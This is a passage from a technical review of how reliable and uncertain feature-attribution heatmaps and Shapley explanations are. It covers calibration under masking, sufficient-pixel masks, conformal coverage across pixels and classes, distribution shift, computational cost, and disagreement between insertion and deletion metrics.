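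On four tabular datasets, Zhu and colleagues compared the lengths of these intervals with the range of Shapley values over 100 bootstrap retrainings. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.92 for random forests, which average many trees, and between 0.36 and 0.57 for single trees. The correlations may be lower for single trees because retraining can change a tree's whole structure, which the method does not account for. Rank correlation measures only whether features are ordered similarly by how much they vary, so the intervals could still be too long or too short. The method also works only for trees and has no direct equivalent for image networks.

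Less confident predictions from random forests tended to have longer intervals. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) uses a similar relationship to decide which predictions to explain. It measures a model's epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from limited training data, by how much the predicted probability varies across an ensemble or dropout runs. This takes far fewer queries than LIME, about 50 instead of 5,000 in the paper's example, and doesn't require a heatmap.

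In one experiment, they grouped rows from three tabular datasets by low, medium or high uncertainty, added noise to the features, and compared the SHAP rankings before and after. The rankings changed most in the high-uncertainty group on all three datasets. In another, they rejected the most uncertain half of a set of noisy rows. The table gives the average agreement between the rankings with and without noise, measured by Kendall's τ (1 means identical rankings).

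| Data | Random forest with TreeSHAP, all rows | Most certain half | Neural network with LIME, all rows | Most certain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Dry Bean | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

For LIME on the wine data, rejecting uncertain rows made the average slightly worse. Mikriukov and colleagues expect a weak signal when uncertainty varies little between rows, as it does for wine. The second experiment mixed ten noise levels and measured uncertainty after adding the noise, so some of the gains elsewhere may come from rejecting the noisiest rows. The first experiment avoids this, so it is better evidence.

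They also report that explanations of low-uncertainty predictions are more faithful. Replacing the top SHAP features with typical values changed the log-odds of these predictions more than those of uncertain ones. But the log-odds of confident predictions can fall further. A drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.5 changes the log-odds by 4.6, while a drop from 0.6 to 0.5 changes them by only 0.4. Replacing random features in the same rows would have shown how much of the difference comes from the explanations.

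The evidence for images is weaker. Mikriukov and colleagues tested 100 pictures of tomato leaves at seven noise levels, including no noise. Across the levels, average uncertainty and average heatmap similarity had a rank correlation of −1. Any two averages would have this correlation if one rose steadily with noise and the other fell, so the result doesn't show that, among ordinary photographs without added noise, the uncertain ones have less reliable heatmaps.

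### Randomising weights and labels

Without correct attributions to compare against, one can at least damage the model deliberately and check whether the spread changes. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, extend an existing check for heatmaps in this way. One test replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting near the input, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels. They expect the standard deviation of the attributions to rise in both tests.

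On a table of Californian house prices, they tried four methods with two explainers. Only deep ensembles passed both tests with both explainers.

| Method | Guided Backpropagation, weights | Guided Backpropagation, labels | LIME, weights | LIME, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Dropout | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| DropConnect | fail | fail | fail | fail |
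| Flipout | fail | fail | fail | pass |

The paper's conclusion that dropout always passes therefore contradicts its own results.

For images, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye tested only dropout, on CIFAR-10, and used a different criterion. They measured the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, where 1 means identical, and counted a fall as a pass. But similarity can fall whether the uncertainty goes up or down. With Integrated Gradients, replacing the learned weights with random ones made the example map of standard deviations almost blank, which means the reported uncertainty nearly vanished. This fails the original criterion, but they counted it as a pass. After training on shuffled labels, the standard deviation map for Integrated Gradients still had a similarity of 0.89 to the original.

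A likely cause of the blank map is that the random weights made the gradients small, which shrinks the attributions and their standard deviations together. Dividing each standard deviation by the mean attribution would correct for the change in scale, but this ratio is least stable when the attributions are small.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raises a related problem with the original checks for heatmaps, which randomise layers starting from the output. A heatmap with a random component can score well because noise alone makes the maps before and after randomisation differ. Randomising the upper layers also leaves some of the network's activity nearly unchanged, so a good heatmap may rightly change little. Noise alone can also make maps of standard deviations differ, so their similarity scores have the same weakness.

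Whether the uncertainty should rise depends on what it is meant to describe. A network with random weights is still a fixed function, so it has exact Shapley values that enough queries can estimate precisely. Narrow intervals from BayesSHAP would be correct for such a network, although they would fail this check. A rise makes sense for spread across models retrained on shuffled labels, because those labels give the networks no common pattern to learn.

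## Limits that come from image data

A photograph has tens of thousands of closely related pixels, and removing some of them rarely leaves a natural picture. Training more networks, or querying one of them more often, doesn't solve these problems.

### False confidence in half-covered pictures

A classifier trained on whole photographs still scores every class when a grey mask covers half of a photograph. A change in the score can therefore come from the mask itself rather than from the loss of what it covers.

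Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured how masking affects a network's confidence. A network's probabilities are well calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. (This has nothing to do with setting a conformal threshold.) For a group of pictures with the same output, the calibration error is

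P₁ log(P₁/f₁) + P₂ log(P₂/f₂) + …,

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the network's probabilities and P₁, P₂ and so on are the actual shares of the classes. If the network gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10%, but only 60% of these pictures show dogs, the error is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31.

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the network less confident. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, divides the share of the picture that is masked into ten ranges and fits a separate constant for each, using 200 labelled pictures with ten masks each. The table gives the calibration error at the worst masking level for four ImageNet networks.

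| Network | Zero baseline, uncorrected | Zero, temperature scaling | Zero, ReCalX | Blur, uncorrected | Blur, ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 | 0.416 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

ReCalX removed between 80% and 97% of the worst error. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on unmasked images, made the ViT worse. Blurring did much less harm than blanking for three of the networks but just as much harm for ResNet50, so a baseline that suits one network may not suit another.

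The correction can change an explanation considerably. In the horse photograph with two superpixels, the scores for "horse" were 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.5 and 0.3 for the two halves, and 0.1 for the blank picture. Suppose ReCalX doesn't change the score for the whole picture but divides the raw scores (logits) by 2 when half or more of the picture is covered. If the only other class is "not a horse", the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.40 and 0.25, and the Shapley values fall from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.38 and 0.27.

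### What the correction achieves

Decker and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far an explanation can be from the one a perfectly calibrated network would give. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference per feature is at most

2E + √(8 log(1/δ)),

where E is the worst calibration error. For 95% probability, the second term is 4.9 even if E is zero. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference can never exceed 4, and the bound rules nothing out. The abstract of the version that Decker and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, claims a proof that miscalibration "directly undermines" local explanations. An upper bound can't show this, because it limits the damage without establishing that there is any.

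The result for global explanations, which describe how features contribute to a network's accuracy over the whole dataset, is stronger because it is an exact identity. The value of a set of features equals the information the masked predictions carry about the class, minus the calibration error, plus a baseline term that is the same for every set. If two sets carry equal information but the network is overconfident when given only the second, the second will get a lower value.

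The experiments give more direct evidence, but the retraining tests used only tabular data. On a table of electricity prices, retraining the network without the three features ranked highest after ReCalX raised its loss by 33%. Leaving out the three features ranked highest without ReCalX raised it by 24%.

Decker and colleagues measured the sensitivity of image explanations, meaning how much they changed when the image changed slightly. With a zero baseline, recalibration lowered KernelSHAP's average sensitivity from 1.465 to 1.125 for DenseNet121 but only from 1.434 to 1.364 for ResNet50. ResNet50 had the largest calibration error and benefited least, so miscalibration is probably not the main cause of its instability. A more stable heatmap also may not show more accurately what the network depends on.

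ReCalX also never changes which class ranks first, because dividing all the raw scores by the same number preserves their order. If a network mistakes a half-covered dog for a cat, it still does so after the correction, but with less confidence. For a given retained region, ReCalX therefore does not change the result of the fidelity check that Alkhatib and Lowry use. It can help only by producing a different heatmap.

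All masks of similar size get the same correction, whether they cover a dog or the lawn around it. The corrected Shapley values describe the corrected outputs rather than the network's original ones, so someone auditing a deployed network may want to leave its overconfidence in.

### Pixels that are enough for a network

The part of an image that an explanation retains can preserve the model's prediction and still mean nothing to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues showed in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (2021) that networks trained on CIFAR-10 confidently classified images with 95% of the pixels masked, although people could not recognise anything in the remaining 5%. Networks trained on these scattered pixels alone also reached high accuracy on test images, which shows that the pixels were real statistical clues.

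A speckled heatmap may therefore correctly describe what such a network uses. Smoothing it, or keeping only whole superpixels, makes it easier to read but may hide that the network does not need a recognisable object.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, SEAMS, which searches directly for sufficient pixels. It adjusts a mask by gradient descent to minimise the squared change in the network's output plus a penalty on the mask's size, so that a small part of the picture preserves the output. SEAMS fills the rest with a mixture of a blurred copy of the picture and a copy heavily distorted by rotating, recolouring and partly covering it. At each step, it also shifts, crops and recolours the combined picture so that the mask doesn't depend on an exact arrangement of pixels.

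They then kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the others from their neighbours, with some added noise. With SEAMS, a ViT gave the original class an average probability of 74%, compared with 56% for the best competing method. The standard deviation was 24 percentage points, so 10% of the pixels was far too few for some pictures.

The masks were reasonably stable when the search restarted from a different random seed. Two masks for the same network shared, on average, 62% of the area that either covered, compared with only 13% for masks from a small ViT and a small ConvNeXt. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. This is plausible, but a sufficient mask shows only one way to preserve a prediction, so each network might also recognise the class from the other's pixels. Testing each mask on the other network would show whether it can.

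In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to mark one or a few strawberries, because these are enough for the prediction, even if the others also affect the score. Trędowicz and colleagues also point out that a mask is sufficient only with the fill they used.

In a study of retinal photographs of premature babies, SEAMS marked blood vessels and the border of the area without vessels, both of which are relevant to a disease that can cause blindness. The study treats whether a marked area is medically meaningful as a separate question from whether it is faithful to the network, and leaves the medical question to expert inspection. No threshold on the network's prediction can replace that inspection, because the prediction contains no information about what a doctor would find meaningful.

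### Masks that give away the class

The shape of a mask can also carry information about the class. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues studied methods that train two networks together: a selector that picks a few features of each input, and a predictor that predicts the class from those features alone. The selector could learn to keep the top left pixel of every cat picture and the bottom right pixel of every dog picture. The predictor would then get every class right from the pixel's position, although the explanation would contain nothing about cats or dogs.

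One remedy is to judge explanations with a predictor trained on randomly masked inputs. Random masks have no connection with the class, so this predictor can't learn to infer the class from the mask. But it is a different model from the one the user wanted to understand.

A classifier trained on whole photographs cannot have learned such a code, but a mask can still mislead it. If a heatmap marks a bird-shaped piece of clear sky, the cut-out may look like a bird. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) describes ROAD, a modified deletion test whose inventors noticed that the masks alone can reveal the class. ROAD fills each gap from the neighbouring pixels to make the outline harder to see. A user could also cut the same shape out of an unrelated picture and query the network once. If it predicts "bird" again, the outline is probably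 responsible.

### 50,176 intervals for one picture

If each pixel of a 224 × 224 picture has an interval with 95% coverage, an average of about 2,500 intervals per picture miss their correct values, however the errors are related. At one extreme, every picture has about 2,500 misses, and at the other, 95% of pictures have none and every interval misses in the rest. Which extreme is closer to the truth can't be determined from the separate guarantees.

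The Bonferroni correction would require at least 1,003,519 calibration images, each with a reference explanation, to achieve 95% joint coverage, meaning a 95% chance that all the intervals in an image are correct at once.

Calibrating the largest error in each picture takes far fewer pictures, only 19 for 95% joint coverage. We record the largest pixel error in each calibration picture, take the usual conformal threshold of these maxima, and use it as the half-width for every pixel of a new picture. If the new picture's largest error is within the threshold, all its other errors are too.

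Covering every pixel at once requires wider intervals. If the errors were independent and normal with the same standard deviation, covering a single pixel with 95% probability would take 1.96 standard deviations on each side, and covering all 50,176 would take about 4.9. One badly explained pixel per image could make the intervals much wider still. Dividing each error by an estimate of its usual size before taking the maximum over pixels prevents a few unreliable pixels from widening the intervals for all the others.

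For an image with 50 superpixels, separate 95% intervals give an average of 2.5 misses. A Bonferroni correction requires 999 calibration images, and the largest-error method widens the intervals to about 3.3 standard deviations. The largest-error method can be used even if the seventh superpixel is sky in one image and a wheel in another, because it uses only the largest error in each image.

An average superpixel contains about 1,000 pixels, the area of a 32 × 32 square, so a small lesion or source tag shares one attribution with its surroundings. The choice of superpixel algorithm also matters. In the bird experiments in Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, switching from one algorithm to another raised an existing explainer's insertion score from 0.666 to 0.725. Replacing that explainer with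 the paper's own method, while keeping the better algorithm, raised the score only to 0.737.

Calibration against the model's prediction avoids the problem of joint coverage, because it makes only one claim about each picture.

### Fifteen pictures per flower

The error rate of a conformal threshold is an average over all kinds of pictures. If the 102 classes in Flowers 102 were equally common, an explainer could fail on every picture of five classes, succeed on all the others and still have a success rate of 95.1%. The guarantee would not help someone interested in one of those five flowers.

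The obvious remedy is to calibrate each class separately, grouping pictures by predicted class because the true class of a new picture is unknown. The rank argument works within each group. But a 95% threshold needs at least 19 pictures per group, because with fewer, even the most conservative recorded threshold can't guarantee the 95% level. The table shows how this would work for the six datasets that Alkhatib and Lowry used, assuming their calibration pictures were spread evenly across classes.

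| Dataset | Calibration pictures per class | Rank of the 95% threshold, from the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers 102 | 15 | none available |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 25 | 1st |
| Cards | 29 | 1st |
| Animals 10 | 134 | 6th |
| Imagenette | 292 | 14th |
| Dogs and Cats | 1,594 | 79th |

For a typical flower class, a 95% guarantee requires keeping the whole image. A 90% guarantee is possible because it needs only nine images, but the most difficult image would set the threshold for the class.

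The same happens at 95% for the pets and the cards. With 25 independent pictures in a class, the chance that the lowest recorded threshold covers less than 90% of future pictures is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. We should expect this to happen to two or three of the 37 pet breeds, and nobody could tell which ones without more data.

Merging similar classes into pairs would give each pair of flowers about 31 calibration pictures, enough for a 95% guarantee, but the guarantee would again hold only on average over the pair. The groups that matter may also be defined by something other than class. A hospital might need the method to work for patients of every age, and an age group with 15 scans would present the same difficulty as a flower with 15 photographs.

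### Blur, noise and a new camera

The guarantee also requires new pictures to be exchangeable with the calibration pictures, and pictures from a new camera may not be. Suppose they are slightly blurred, which makes the network less confident and shrinks every attribution by 40%. Of the ten example thresholds used earlier, only the lowest (0.12) is below the calibrated threshold of 0.21. If all ten shrink by 40%, four are below it, so the calibrated threshold would be too high for four pictures in ten instead of one.

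Alkhatib and Lowry's scaled score would cancel this change, but it wouldn't help if the blur made the network use other parts of the picture.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much explanations deteriorate on unfamiliar pictures. They ranked image regions by how much each adds to those already chosen, for a network trained on CUB bird photographs. The insertion and deletion scores below are for the existing ranking method on the better superpixels.

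| Pictures | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.725 | 0.027 |
| Another bird collection, NABirds | 0.523 | 0.017 |
| CUB with noise and distortions | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures without animals | 0.311 | 0.026 |

The paper mentions drops of up to 40%, but the insertion score fell by 49% on the distorted birds. The deletion score, where lower is better, fell too. Both would fall if the network gave lower scores to unfamiliar pictures, whether or not the heatmaps got worse. Dividing each curve by the network's score for the full picture would help separate the effect of lower network scores from that of worse heatmaps.

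Gupta and colleagues' own method adds random noise to the network's weights and favors regions for which the network's gradients remain typical of its training data. On the distorted bird images, it raised the insertion score from 0.368 to 0.380, which recovers very little of the drop. They didn't test conformal thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show how far fidelity would fall below its target after such a shift.

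Calibration against the model's prediction needs neither reference explanations nor labels. After installing a new camera, a hospital can therefore collect a thousand of its pictures, measure fidelity on some of them and recalibrate on the others. This doesn't help with a change that affects only occasional pictures, such as a dirty lens, unless someone notices it.

### 1.3 million model calls

Explaining the 1,336 calibration pictures of Animals 10 with 1,000 queries each takes 1.3 million model calls. That takes 22 minutes at 1,000 calls a second, or 37 hours for a larger network that runs 10 calls a second. Searching 99 thresholds per picture adds about a tenth to the total. The hospital has to repeat this work whenever it retrains the network, and much of it whenever it changes the camera.

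SEAMS takes longer, at 49 seconds per picture on one graphics card, so 1,336 pictures would take 18 hours. That was the main comparison, which used 6,000 forward and backward passes through the network for each picture. Trędowicz and colleagues also tried a tenth of the steps, which took 4.9 seconds. On 100 pictures, the shorter search did better when only 10% of the pixels remained, with an average class probability of 80% instead of 73%. A longer search concentrates the mask on fewer pixels and leaves the rest without a useful order.

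A network trained to produce heatmaps does most of its computation during training. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, report that such a network, Ra-NEM, takes 0.004 seconds on average, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE, which averages many random masks according to the scores they produce. Training Ra-NEM took ten rounds through about 10,000 pictures with six masks each, or about 600,000 masked pictures. That is less than half the number of queries in the Animals 10 example, although each one takes more computation because the heatmap network has to learn from it. However, RISE scored clearly better on one of the four networks they explained, and Ra-NEM sometimes highlighted the wrong area.

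### Insertion and deletion disagree

If a score could measure the quality of any heatmap without a reference explanation, researchers could calibrate against it instead. Insertion and deletion scores seem suitable because they use only the network's output. Sarpong and Commey consider this an advantage but warn that both scores depend on the baseline.

Vandersmissen and Oramas tested eight explainers on ImageNet pictures. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-50. Grad-CAM combines the network's coarse internal maps, SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and "blurred" means the researchers blurred the finished heatmap.

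| Explainer | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.603 | 0.071 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 |

Of the eight explainers, RISE ranked first on insertion and sixth on deletion, while Integrated Gradients ranked first on deletion and seventh on insertion. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.62, so an explainer that ranks higher on one score usually ranks lower on the other.

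Blurring a heatmap adds no information about the network, yet it raised SmoothGrad's insertion score from 0.387 to 0.565. A network recognises little from scattered pixels on a plain background, but removing the same pixels from a full picture can badly impair recognition. Heatmaps with smooth patches therefore tend to do well on insertion, while speckled ones tend to do well on deletion.

Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that the two scores embody opposite ideas of a good explanation, based on correlations between −0.64 and −0.72, calculated across pictures for each explainer separately. This is weaker evidence than the disagreement between explainers, because a picture that the network recognises easily will keep a high class score during both insertion and deletion. That improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score, even if the heatmaps are equally good for all pictures.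 The disagreement between explainers doesn't have this problem, but it is based on only eight of them.

### Different baselines, different winners

Researchers also disagree about how much the baseline affects the rankings. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the order of explainers is highly sensitive to it. Møller and colleagues ranked explainers by insertion score minus deletion score for a ConvNeXt network and found the same order with three baselines, but they compared only three explainers in this test.

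| Explainer | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

RISE's lead over Integrated Gradients shrank from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur. Two explainers with closer initial scores could easily have swapped ranks, so the results are compatible. A large difference that persists with several baselines is reasonable evidence that one explainer orders pixels better for this test, but a small difference with a single baseline is not.

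Ra-NEM did well partly because Møller and colleagues trained it to maximise these scores. It also changed a ResNet50's prediction by removing less of the picture than RISE did (17% instead of 24%), but this is another removal test. A high score is not independent evidence about an explainer trained to maximise it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) investigates this problem by optimising the insertion curve directly and then examining the computation inside the network. The study interprets a high insertion score only as evidence that the retained pixels are sufficient for the prediction along the series of masked pictures used in the test. The network may reach the same class through different internal computations when given the full picture.

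### Reliable scores and valid ones

Psychologists have a similar problem when they test a trait that they can't observe directly. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applies psychologists' methods to heatmaps. It ranks the explainers by their scores on each image and uses Krippendorff's α to measure how well the rankings agree. α is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so if the observed disagreement is 0.3 and chance would give 0.6, α is 0.5. A score with an α near 0 is useless for choosing an explainer, because the explainer that scores best on one set of images may score worst on another.

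High agreement makes a score reliable, but Fresz and colleagues stress that a reliable score need not be valid, that is, it may not measure what it is supposed to. A score that always favoured smooth heatmaps would rank explainers consistently, regardless of what the network depended on.

To come closer to measuring validity, they use mosaics of four photographs, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. One of their scores is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two photographs from the class being explained. This requires class labels but no object outlines. A heatmap that marks the source tag in a horse photograph would rightly count as correct for the Fisher-vector model, because the tag lies within that photograph. But the score doesn't measure whether the heatmap marks the right part of the photograph. It also wrongly penalises an accurate heatmap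 if the network responds to something in one of the other photographs, such as a similar tag in a photograph of a car.

Even a perfectly reliable insertion score would be a poor substitute for reference explanations in conformal calibration, because a user can check it directly for each new picture, as with the predicted class. By the bound that Møller and colleagues prove, 738 randomly chosen points on the insertion curve are enough to estimate the area under it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. An interval around the score also can't be turned into one around an attribution, because the score depends only on how the attribution ranks the pixels.
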